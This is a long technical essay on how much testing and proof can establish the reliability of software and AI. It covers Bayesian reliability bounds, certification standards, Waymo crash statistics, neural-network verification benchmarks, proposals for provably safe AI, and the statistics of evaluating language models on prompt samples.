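Butler and Finelli ask how long a test must be. Littlewood and Strigini start from the clean run itself and ask how long the system is likely to keep working. They assume that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate λ, so that the chance of surviving a further t hours is e^(−λt). Their assessor starts out treating every rate as equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, the assessor's probability density for λ is t₀e^(−λt₀), and averaging the survival chance over it gives

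∫ e^(−λt) t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t),

where the integral runs over all rates from zero upward. After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of surviving another 100 is 91%, and the chance of surviving another 1,000 is 50%. The chance of surviving a million more is 0.1%. A clean run thus gives even odds of an equally long clean run in the future. An assessor who wants even odds of a billion hours without a failure has to observe a billion first.

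Littlewood and Strigini admit that treating all failure rates as equally likely is unrealistic, because engineers usually know something about how the software was built. But stronger initial beliefs help only if they are already close to the conclusion. In one example, an assessor wants to conclude from a thousand-hour test that a system has a 50% chance of running for a million hours. One set of beliefs that gives this result starts with a 46% chance, so the test raises it by only four percentage points.

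### Software that may have no faults

Aviation regulators' standard for software, DO-178C, sets objectives for how developers specify, review and test their code, but doesn't ask them to measure its failure rate. Four levels of software have objectives, ranging from 26 for the least critical level to 71 for the most critical. Daniels and Tudor quote the standard's warning that meeting the objectives for a level does not imply any particular failure rate. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini criticised an earlier version because it seemed to them to require a very low failure probability but accept evidence that could not establish one.

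Yet careful development and review may be better evidence for something else, namely that the software has no dangerous faults at all. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, use this idea to explain how certification might work. Let P(nf) be the probability that the software has no faults of the relevant kind, and let p be its failure probability per use if it does have some. The probability that it survives n independent uses is then

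P(nf) + (1 − P(nf))(1 − p)ⁿ.

The first term stays constant as n grows because fault-free software never fails, while the second shrinks because faulty software has another chance to fail with each use. If P(nf) is 0.9 and p is one in a million, the chance of surviving 1,000 flights is 99.99%. For ten million flights it is 90.0005%, almost all of it from the first term.

The probability that software has no faults is useful for assessing long-lived systems. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, consider a system that will face 10,000 demands in its lifetime. To be 90% sure that it will survive them all, an assessor could show that its failure probability is at most one in 100,000 per demand. A 90% probability that the system has no faults gives at least the same assurance, even if the number of demands rises to a million.

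Few people would accept that evidence alone, because in the other 10% of cases the software might fail on one flight in a hundred. Testing can make this unlikely. Suppose the software has passed r tests and has to survive m more uses. Its chance of doing so is

[P(nf) + (1 − P(nf))(1 − p)^(r+m)] / [P(nf) + (1 − P(nf))(1 − p)^r].

This is the two-value prior again, but nobody has to guess p. If p were large, the tests would almost certainly have exposed the fault, and if it were tiny, even faulty software would probably survive. The assessor uses the value in between that gives the lowest chance of survival. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that spreading the doubt over many values of p can't give a lower result, so this one is a guaranteed minimum for anyone who accepts P(nf).

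The table compares these minimum values with the prediction from the prior that treats all rates as equally likely.

| Future uses for each past clean use | All rates equally likely | P(nf) = 50%, worst case | P(nf) = 90%, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 83% | 97.4% |
| 10 | 9% | 60% | 93% |
| 100 | 1% | 52% | 90.5% |

Even a 50% chance of no faults makes a big difference to predictions about the near future. For predictions far beyond the test, the guarantee falls to P(nf), and the testing hardly matters. The worst value of p also depends on r and m, so an assessor who works it out for one prediction can't reuse it for another and still call the result conservative.

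Rushby and colleagues apply this to aircraft. Flight tests before certification may provide about 1,000 flights without a failure, while a successful type makes a hundred million or more flights in its lifetime. So they suggest that regulators initially need confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are in service. If those months pass without a failure, they add evidence for the next six, and so on as the fleet grows. But the early passengers bear part of the risk, and before the first commercial flight the guaranteed chance that the type never has such a failure is barely above P(nf).

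Much therefore depends on how assessors estimate P(nf). Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all of its first n projects, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight successful projects, and reaching 99% takes 98. The earlier projects must also resemble the new one, and someone has to know that they were free of faults. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was systematically recording how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false. The formula is sound, but without such records its most important input, P(nf), is largely a matter of judgement.

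### Test counts in IEC 61508

IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, includes an advisory table of how much failure-free experience existing software needs. It distinguishes four safety integrity levels, with level 4 the strictest, and treats systems that act on demand separately from those that run continuously. Daniels and Tudor reproduce the table.

| Level | Failure probability per demand | Clean demands for 95% (99%) confidence | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours for 95% confidence |
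|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 300 (460) | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3,000 (4,600) | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 30,000 (46,000) | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 300,000 (460,000) | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion |

The numbers follow from the 3/n rule, applied to the stricter end of each range. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) applies the rule to the more lenient end, so its figures are ten times smaller. The paper describes a customer who wants to use an operating system at level 3 and has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours for it. That is more than enough under the paper's table but only a third of what the standard's table requires.

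Ladkin and Littlewood's main objection is that the customer can't use either table. A failure-free record is evidence only for the distribution of inputs that produced it, and for an operating system, one "input" is everything that happens between starting and shutting down, including the timing. Such a sequence almost never occurs twice, so they can't see how anyone would show that the old and new distributions match. The customer would also have to know that the logs recorded every failure.

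Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distributions must be identical, not just similar. They give the example of software with a hidden maintenance mode that one combination of inputs switches on. If that combination never occurred in the old use but sometimes occurs in the new one, the software will fail despite its clean record. The requirement can be relaxed a little, since a change that affects one input in 100,000 can raise p by at most one in 100,000. That increase hardly matters for a level 1 claim, but it equals the lower limit of level 4.

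Daniels and Tudor go further and reject most statistical claims about software. In one of their examples, a program that can't handle 29 February starts running on 1 March 2016. By 28 February 2020 it has run for 35,040 hours without a failure, and the next day it fails. They also argue that running a million copies for an hour each is not the same as running one copy for a million hours. A million copies started together would all run on the same date, for instance, and none would run long enough for a slowly filling counter to overflow.

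These cases don't refute the 3/n rule, because their tests were not independent draws from the conditions of later use. But an engineer with only a log of operating hours may be unable to detect this. The rule is easier to defend for protection systems that return to the same initial state after each demand. Ladkin and Littlewood treat these systems as suitable for statistical evaluation, provided someone verifies the reset.

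### The mileage needed for self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have a less demanding target than flight-control software because they are compared with human drivers. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) states that Americans have about one fatality per 100 million miles of driving, and that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles to demonstrate at least that level of safety with 95% confidence. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* quotes the more exact human rate behind this figure, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, all of which must be driven without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

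A car exactly as safe as a human driver would almost certainly fail this test. It would cause an average of three deaths in 275 million miles and have a 5% chance of causing none. Only a much safer car is likely to pass, and each death adds to the distance required. The 95% bound reaches the human rate after 435 million miles with one death and after about 580 million with two.

Injuries are much more common, so evidence about them accumulates faster. RAND puts the human rate at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. By the same calculation, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough.

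RAND also pointed out that it might not be possible to measure the safety of self-driving cars accurately until very many were on public roads. Deploying them early could speed up improvement and save more lives overall than waiting, unless crashes caused a backlash that stopped the industry.

### Injuries and deaths in Waymo's record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

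| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The evidence on injuries is strong. Waymo's figures imply about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024. With that many crashes, chance could shift the 82% reduction by only a few percentage points. The benchmark is less certain, because Waymo adjusts it for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that human drivers don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the expected number would fall to about 700, and Waymo would still have 74% fewer.

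In 2025 Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covering the first 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo, crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less frequent than for human drivers. In the latest data, which cover nearly five times the distance, the reduction is 93%.

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. Their *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* covers about 50 million driverless miles and reports that Waymo's crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers. Self-driving companies must report even very minor contact, so the researchers read the crash reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 for driverless Waymo cars. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives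 the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The difference would disappear only if the researchers had missed about 140 reportable crashes, which seems unlikely.

Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies by city. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on a small sample. For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81% overall, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

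Waymo's record is still too short to show that its cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. The distance is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths, and there has been at least one. The news article *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell onto the road and was hit by another vehicle. If that was the only death, the 95% upper bound on the death rate is about 1.7 per 100 million miles, above the human rate of 1.09. Waymo says its cars now drive more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, the bound would fall below 1.09 in the spring of 2027 if nobody else died.

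RAND's benchmark is somewhat too strict for Waymo, though. It covers every kind of road in the country, while Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways. It also counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved, whereas a company's record includes every fatal crash involving any of its cars.

Deaths are too rare to compare on their own, so Waymo counts them together with serious injuries. Its cars had about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58, so even allowing for chance, their rate is probably at least 85% lower. It is reasonable to expect fewer deaths as well, provided that Waymo's serious crashes are not much more likely to be fatal than those of human drivers, but three crashes are too few to check that.

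None of these results covers driving conditions the cars have not met. Waymo says its cities in the comparison have no appreciable snowfall. In May 2026 it paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars behave around construction sites. Analysts cited in Quartz (2026) point to a similar limitation, that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance.

### Software updates and the mileage count

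The fleet's software kept changing over the 271 million miles. Daniels and Tudor hold that any change restarts the count, unless the developer can justify keeping the earlier data. At 4 million miles a week, an unchanged version would need 69 weeks to cover RAND's 275 million miles.

Suppose instead that each version stays on the road for a month and covers about 17 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 65 injury crashes and Waymo, at its current rate, about 12, so a month is long enough to show that a new version is still better than human drivers at avoiding injuries. Human drivers would have between three and four crashes that caused serious injury or death, so even a month with no such crashes would only just be enough to show that the new version is better at avoiding them, at 95% confidence. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about 0.2 deaths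 over the same distance, so a month without a death is almost no evidence that the new version causes fewer deaths.

Adding up miles from different software versions requires assuming that the updates did not make the cars more dangerous. Waymo's record gives this assumption some support. The reduction in crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 94% over the 220 million miles to March 2026, according to Waymo (2026), and 95% three months later. But these cumulative totals change slowly, so miles from earlier versions could hide a recent fault for some time. Littlewood and Strigini raise the same problem for repairs to safety-critical software, where there is no limit to how much damage a bad change can do. Ruling out such damage by observation requires a long run after the change.

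Waymo evaluates each release before deployment rather than relying on the mileage record to approve it. It sets out its reasons in a safety case, a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and uses the miles driven afterwards to check that judgement.

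## Small neural networks: proof and coverage

Waymo's cars rely on neural networks that nobody has proved correct, though proofs exist for much smaller networks. A neural network is a long calculation with constants, called parameters, that training adjusts to fit examples. It consists of layers of units, or neurons. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies an activation function to the result. The most common activation function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0.

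### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is the standard early case. Its designers computed advisories in advance and stored them in a lookup table of about two gigabytes, and researchers trained 45 small networks to replace the table. Each network has 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 parameters. The five inputs are the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for the possible advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

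Five binary32 inputs have about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ combinations, too many to test. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues instead proved properties, each of which restricts the outputs to a stated range for every combination of inputs in stated ranges. For example, if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" must stay below a fixed limit.

Researchers still use ten of these properties as a benchmark. They check four on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 questions. Some questions originally took days to answer, and some runs never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) that three tools answered all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per question. The properties hold in 139 cases and fail in 47. For each failure,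 the tools supply a counterexample that anyone can check by running the network.

The 139 proofs don't show that two aircraft will stay apart. Separation also depends on the sensors and on how the aircraft respond, and the ten properties describe only part of what makes an advisory good.

### How a proof covers a range of inputs

Suppose a network has one input x, between 0 and 1, and two units that both compute ReLU(x). Its output is the first unit minus the second, so it is always 0. A simple tool tracks only the range of each unit. It calculates that both units lie between 0 and 1, so the output must lie between −1 and 1. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that the output stays below 0.2.

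The tool can get tighter limits on the output by splitting the input range into ten pieces. When x is between 0.3 and 0.4, the values of both units are also between 0.3 and 0.4, so the output must lie between −0.1 and 0.1. The other nine pieces give the same limits, which proves the property for every x. Researchers call this method branch and bound.

Splitting each of five inputs into ten pieces gives 100,000 boxes, which a computer can handle. A small colour image has 3,072 inputs and would need 10³⁰⁷² boxes, so tools for image networks often split on the units instead. A ReLU unit either passes its sum on or returns 0, and once the tool fixes which each unit does, the rest of the calculation is linear. The best tools also express the bounds on each unit as linear functions of the inputs. In the example, both units equal x, so these bounds would immediately show that the difference is 0.

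A checker for the Pentium's divider has to examine 2,048 table cells, whatever the operands. Neural networks have no such fixed number of cases to check. The 300 units of an ACAS Xu network could in principle be on or off in 2³⁰⁰ combinations, and Katz and colleagues proved that the general verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

### What the tools could prove in 2026

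The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 questions. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of them, or 94%. The table shows its results on four of the 24 sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Scores stay within limits over ranges of inputs | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same class for a whole box of similar inputs | 1,080 of 1,080 |
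| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same class after a tiny change to every pixel | 123 of 200 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Same class after small changes to between one and all pixel values | 18 of 18 |

Each of the 18 proofs for VGG-16 covers small changes to a single picture and guarantees nothing about any other picture. These are much narrower claims than the ACAS Xu properties, which cover whole regions of possible encounters.

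The competition's two transformers, the type of network behind language models, have only two or three layers and label about 60% of their images correctly. The allowed change was 1/255 of the brightness range, and the organisers of this set had left out images that a simple method could verify. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 questions. That result is hard to trust because the set also leaves out nearly all images with known counterexamples, so wrong "proved" answers would seldom be detected. ACT gave ten wrong answers in other sets.

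Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Most of these errors came from one unfinished tool, but even the winner made a mistake, in a set with deliberately hidden counterexamples. A separate program can't yet check an answer of "proved" from such a tool, so it isn't a formal proof in the strict sense. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. They would be particularly useful for the runner-up, Vibecheck, whose developers had an AI coding assistant write it over two months. Vibecheck made no recorded errors, but anyone who relies on its proofs has to trust that code.

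Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them somewhat less accurate. One of the competition's networks labels 83.5% of a standard set of small photographs correctly. For 66.0% of the photographs, α,β-CROWN could also prove that the label stays right if no pixel value changes by more than 2/255. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Even with this training, 2,994 of 60,000 checks on six networks reached the 1,000-second time limit without finishing.

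The sentence classifiers come closest to how chatbots are used. One of them recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A language model turns the sentence into 30 numbers, which a small network classifies. The tools check the small network on boxes of points, each containing several rewordings of one sentence. They found a wrongly classified point in 662 of the 1,080 boxes, though such a point need not correspond to any real sentence. The proof does not cover the language model.

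*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a method applied to a complete language model, the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. The method tries to certify that the most likely next token stays the same when the numbers that represent a given text change very slightly. With a safety factor of 1.5, some certificates were wrong. A factor of 2 removed the errors that the researchers could find, but it cut the share of certified cases at one setting from 54% to 40%. The assurance therefore again comes from testing, here with 50 texts at each setting. Even if these were a random sample and the search for errors missed nothing, the 3/n rule would only show that fewer than 6% of texts receive a false certificate.

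### Proofs about the program that runs

Most of these tools treat a network as a function of real numbers, but the program that runs it rounds after every operation. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give an example in which this matters. The activation function SoftSign is

SoftSign(x) = x / (1 + |x|).

For positive x, x/(1 + x) never decreases as x grows in exact arithmetic, but in binary32 it sometimes does. At x = 15 the result is exactly 0.9375. At x = 15 + 3 × 2⁻²⁰, which is three binary32 numbers higher, the denominator is 16 + 3 × 2⁻²⁰ before rounding. Binary32 numbers just above 16 are 2⁻¹⁹ apart, so the denominator is halfway between two of them, and ties-to-even rounds it up to 16 + 4 × 2⁻²⁰. This lowers the quotient to about 0.93749996. The nearest binary32 number is about 0.93749994, which is less than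 the result at x = 15.

A proof that SoftSign never decreases would therefore hold for real numbers but not for the program. The drop is only about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a property with a larger margin can still hold, but this requires showing that the rounding errors stay below the margin after passing through all the layers. Manino and colleagues cite earlier work in which numerical differences were large enough to invalidate many proofs.

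They therefore looked at tools that verify ordinary C programs and take rounding into account. They wrote 912 small programs, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters, each with a property to check and a known answer. They ran eight tools, allowing 15 minutes of computing time per program. On average, the tools gave the right answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%. CBMC was right most often, on 371 programs, but wrong on 121. ESBMC, which Manino and colleagues help to develop, was right on 162 and never wrong. The tools did best on single layers and solved fewer than 10% of the programs in every group of complete networks.

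To establish the known answers, the researchers often tested exhaustively. For example, they trained 16 networks with one input and up to 1,024 units in a layer, and ran each on all of the more than two billion binary32 numbers between −2 and 3. These tests settled all 96 properties of the networks, whereas CBMC solved 45 and ESBMC six. So for a network with a single 32-bit input, testing is currently the better way to get a proof. A second input with the same range would raise the number of tests to about 4.6 × 10¹⁸.

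An early version of the test programs, released by Manino and colleagues, also exposed an error in ESBMC itself. After the repair, ESBMC's wrong verdicts on the current set fell from 295 to zero.

### Neuron coverage

Without a proof, a tester would at least like something like an arithmetic suite, with a measure of how thorough it is. For ordinary software, a common measure is the share of lines of code that the tests execute. This is useless for a neural network, because every input goes through the same multiplications and the first test already executes nearly all the code. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed neuron coverage instead. For a set of tests and a threshold t, it is

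(units whose output exceeds t in at least one test) / (all units).

Neuron coverage is based on the idea that a unit that has never been active may hide a fault, just like a line of code that has never run. But a network's behavior depends on which units are active together. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Full neuron coverage requires only that each unit be active at least once, so a single test would achieve it if one input activated all 300.

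Experiments have not shown that test sets with higher coverage find more failures. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Li, Ma and colleagues found no strong link between the coverage of a set of natural inputs and how many of them the network got wrong. They suspected that earlier successes came from deliberately searching for failures, and that the coverage measure had contributed little. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues changed a method for generating misleading images so that it also raised coverage. The resulting test sets exposed fewer defects, and their images were less natural. Dong, Zhang and colleagues compared 100 networks and reported their finding in the title of their paper, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep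 Neural Networks*.

These studies mostly count deliberately altered inputs as failures, so some other coverage measure might still help with ordinary mistakes. But they give no reason to trust a network more because its tests activated 95% of its units.

Hamlet and Taylor's finding that test classes should be narrow and based on expected faults may explain this. The class "all images that activate unit 17" may include half of all images, with only a few failures scattered among them. In floating-point arithmetic, IEEE 754 names infinities, ties and subnormal numbers, and the designer knows which circuit handles each. A broken circuit therefore gives wrong results for a large share of a class that the tester already planned to test.

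Training adjusts all of a network's parameters together to reduce the total error on the examples, so no part is designed for a particular job, such as recognising half-hidden stop signs. If the network misreads one such sign, engineers usually can't tell which other images it will misread for the same reason. They keep lists of conditions that often cause errors, such as fog, glare and unusual angles, and it makes sense to test these. But they have no argument that the list is complete, or that a network that handles one foggy picture will handle the others. ACAS Xu is easier to test because its five inputs are physical quantities, and a tester can concentrate on the input values where one advisory changes to another.

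### Proposals for guaranteed-safe AI

Some researchers nevertheless want to base the safety of much larger systems on proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable certificate that the actions meet the specification in that model. The certificate may also be a bound on the probability of harm.

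This does not necessarily require a proof about the inside of a large network. If the network proposes a plan or a control program, the verifier can check the proposal and reject anything it can't certify. That avoids the size problem that limits the tools in the competition.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, rely on the fact that a proof may be very hard to find but easy to check. A powerful but untrusted AI could write a program and a proof that the program is safe, and a small, trusted checker would accept the program only if the proof is valid. They also hope that AI will help extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to verify. They consider testing insufficient, partly because attackers will look for the failures it missed.

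Language models wrote the machine-checked Lean proofs about double rounding, which shows that this division of labour can work in mathematics. People still had to write the statements to be proved, and writing such statements about the world is harder. Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof concerns symbols, so a guarantee about physical events is only as good as the model that connects the two. For instance, nobody can model the human body well enough to prove that a new molecule is harmless, or measure a real situation precisely enough to supply the starting values. Dickson does not expect AI to remove these obstacles soon enough to help. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic engineer who helps maintain the testing library Hypothesis, is also sceptical of proofs for near-term systems that act in the real world.

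Much of this disagreement depends on what is to be proved. A modest model is enough to show that a program never writes outside its own memory, or that a plan keeps a robot arm below a certain speed. Showing that an answer will not help anyone make a weapon would require a model of chemistry and of the people who might read it. Dickson's objections seem strong against guarantees of the second kind, but they still allow many of the first.

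### The argument that no certificate is possible

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, first published in March 2026, Agarwal makes a more general claim. The paper defines a system as aligned if its score on some mathematically defined measure is high enough. A verification procedure takes a system and answers "aligned" or "unaligned". It is sound if it never certifies an unaligned system, complete if it never rejects an aligned one, and tractable if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the system. Agarwal argues that if alignment means correct behaviour over an open-ended or unbounded set of inputs, a procedure can have any two of these properties but not all three.

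The first of two theorems, on computation, states that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete and that verifying systems that can carry out any computation is undecidable, meaning that no procedure always gives the right answer. Agarwal accepts that today's language models belong to the first group, because their context and numerical precision are limited.

For that group the theorem assumes that P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, and it concerns only the worst case. In practice, verification tools answer most questions about ACAS Xu in seconds. The theorem also requires completeness, meaning that the procedure must recognise every aligned system, whereas a developer needs a certificate for only one and can choose a design that is easy to verify. Agarwal's proof gives a function that always outputs 1 as an example of an aligned system, and this would be trivial to certify. The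 theorem therefore rules out a fast procedure that works for all systems, which is a much weaker result than the title suggests.

For the second theorem, which concerns information, Agarwal argues that a fast procedure can run the system on only finitely many inputs, and that some misaligned system will give the same outputs as an aligned one on all of them. But by definition the procedure receives the system itself, including its parameters, whereas the proof gives it only the outputs for selected inputs.

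Agarwal's running example shows the difference. The input x lies between 0 and 1, and the system outputs 1 if x is greater than its parameter θ, and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A procedure that can read θ needs only one comparison. Without reading θ, a procedure could still run the system at x = 0.05, where an output of 1 means that θ is below 0.05. This test gives the right answer for every θ except 0.05. Agarwal avoids this by placing the test inputs elsewhere, or by moving the 0.05 limit after the procedure has chosen its inputs.

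An experiment in the same paper also counts against the second theorem. Agarwal trained a small network and tracked ranges from layer to layer, as in the simple tool described earlier, to try to verify that the network's output stays above 0.5 throughout a square region. This worked for up to 49% of the region, covering infinitely many points without running the network on any of them. It failed on larger parts because the ranges became too loose, and more test inputs would not have changed that.

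Another difficulty with applying the theorem to language models is its assumption that, for any finite set of inputs, two systems can agree on the whole set and still differ in alignment. A model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length has only finitely many inputs, and two systems that agree on all of them can't differ in alignment. Checking every prompt is still impractical because there are far too many, but the obstacle is the amount of computation required rather than an infinite input space.

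Some weaker claims still hold. A tester who sees only outputs can't guarantee anything about untested inputs without further assumptions, as Dijkstra argued for his multiplier. If P ≠ NP, no method will quickly give the right answer for every ReLU network. Agarwal is also right that any safety claim should state which inputs it covers, which specification it uses and what chance of error it allows.

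Allowing a small chance of error makes testing much easier, even for a tester who sees only outputs. In Agarwal's example, a system with θ = 0.04 outputs 0 for 4% of inputs, and one with θ = 0.06 outputs 0 for 6%. A tester can tell them apart using about 1,300 inputs drawn uniformly at random, with a 5% chance of error either way.

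## Language models tested on a sample of prompts

No tool can yet prove that a large language model answers every prompt acceptably, so developers grade its answers to a sample of prompts. Applying the 3/n rule requires only those grades. If a tester grades one answer to each of 10,000 prompts drawn at random from real use and finds none wrong, then p, here the chance that one use gives a wrong answer, is below 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. This bound does not depend on the model's size.

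### Failures at a billion uses a day

A model that stays within that bound of 3 failures in 10,000 answers could still fail up to 300,000 times a day if people use it a billion times a day. At that rate, it gives 10,000 answers in less than a second.

| Clean answers | 95% upper bound on p | Failures a day within the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
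| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true number of failures may be much lower. To bring the limit below one expected failure a day, the tester needs three billion clean answers, or three days of traffic. Generating that many may be affordable, but people could hardly grade them all. At a minute per answer, grading would take 25,000 people working full-time for a year.

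With an average of one failure a day, the chance of at least one on any given day is 63%. For a 95% chance of a whole year without a failure, p would have to be below 1.4 × 10⁻¹³. Showing that p is this low takes about 21 trillion answers without a failure, or 58 years of traffic.

Whether 300,000 failures a day are acceptable depends on what they are. A wrong date is usually a nuisance, while working instructions for a weapon could be a disaster, so it makes sense to bound each kind of failure separately. This can also reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a dangerous answer can only follow a request for dangerous help, and one use in 1,000 is such a request. Then three million clean answers to these requests give the same bound as three billion clean answers to ordinary prompts. But the tester has to know how common these requests are and be right that harmless prompts never lead to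 the same failure.

Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* describes one current test, a simulated deployment of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. If a kind of failure never occurred in 54,000 independent tasks, the bound on its rate would be about 1 in 18,000, and that bound would apply only to similar work.

### Related prompts

Ten answers to each of 1,000 prompts are not 10,000 independent tests. If the model handles a prompt well once, it will probably do so again, so the second answer adds less information than an answer to a new prompt would. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect,

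1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of answers per prompt. The correlation ρ is 0 if two answers to the same prompt are no more alike than answers to different prompts, and 1 if they always pass or fail together. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the effective number of tests.

| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective tests out of 10,000 | Bound on p after a clean run |
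|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 5,260 | 0.06% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 1,820 | 0.16% |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.30% |

The formula describes how much an average score varies, not the chance of a clean run, but it gives a cautious result when failures are rare. A bigger problem is that ρ can't be estimated from a clean run, because all the answers agree. A tester who has no other estimate can count prompts and use n = 1,000. The resulting bound holds for any ρ, since a prompt is never more likely to pass ten times than once.

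Different prompts can also be related. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how this affects scores on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template has many variants. A small mathematics model answered the problems, and Qiu repeatedly drew 100 of them. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points when all 100 came from different templates, and 9.2 points when they were ten variants of each of ten templates. The usual 95% interval does not account for shared templates, so its width hardly changed, and it contained the true score in only about half of the ten-template draws.

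The correlation between variants was about 0.74, so the design effect predicts that the standard deviation will grow by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or 2.8, but it grew by a factor of about 3.5. Qiu explains that the draws with 100 different templates included much of the limited supply, which made their scores unusually steady. With a correction for this, the prediction was almost exactly right.

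Other test sets have much weaker correlations. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, and the correlation within a project was only about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Evan Miller (2024) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found a larger loss in reading tests. The DROP benchmark has several questions about each passage, and Miller calculated that allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error. By that measure, DROP's 9,622 questions give only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

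A tester can estimate such a correction from the results themselves, but only if they come from enough sources. When Qiu tried this with tasks from two software projects, the 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time. With tasks from only one project, the intervals never contained it, because results from a single project can't be used to estimate how much projects differ. Qiu got much better intervals by taking the correlation from earlier results for other systems.

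### Answers that change from run to run

A language model samples its answers, so a test suite that passes once may fail the next time. Suppose each of 1,000 prompts has a 0.1% chance of producing a bad answer. A run with one answer per prompt has a 37% chance of producing no bad answers. Even after such a run, the next run with the same model and prompts has a 63% chance of producing at least one. A developer who repeats the suite until it passes therefore learns very little.

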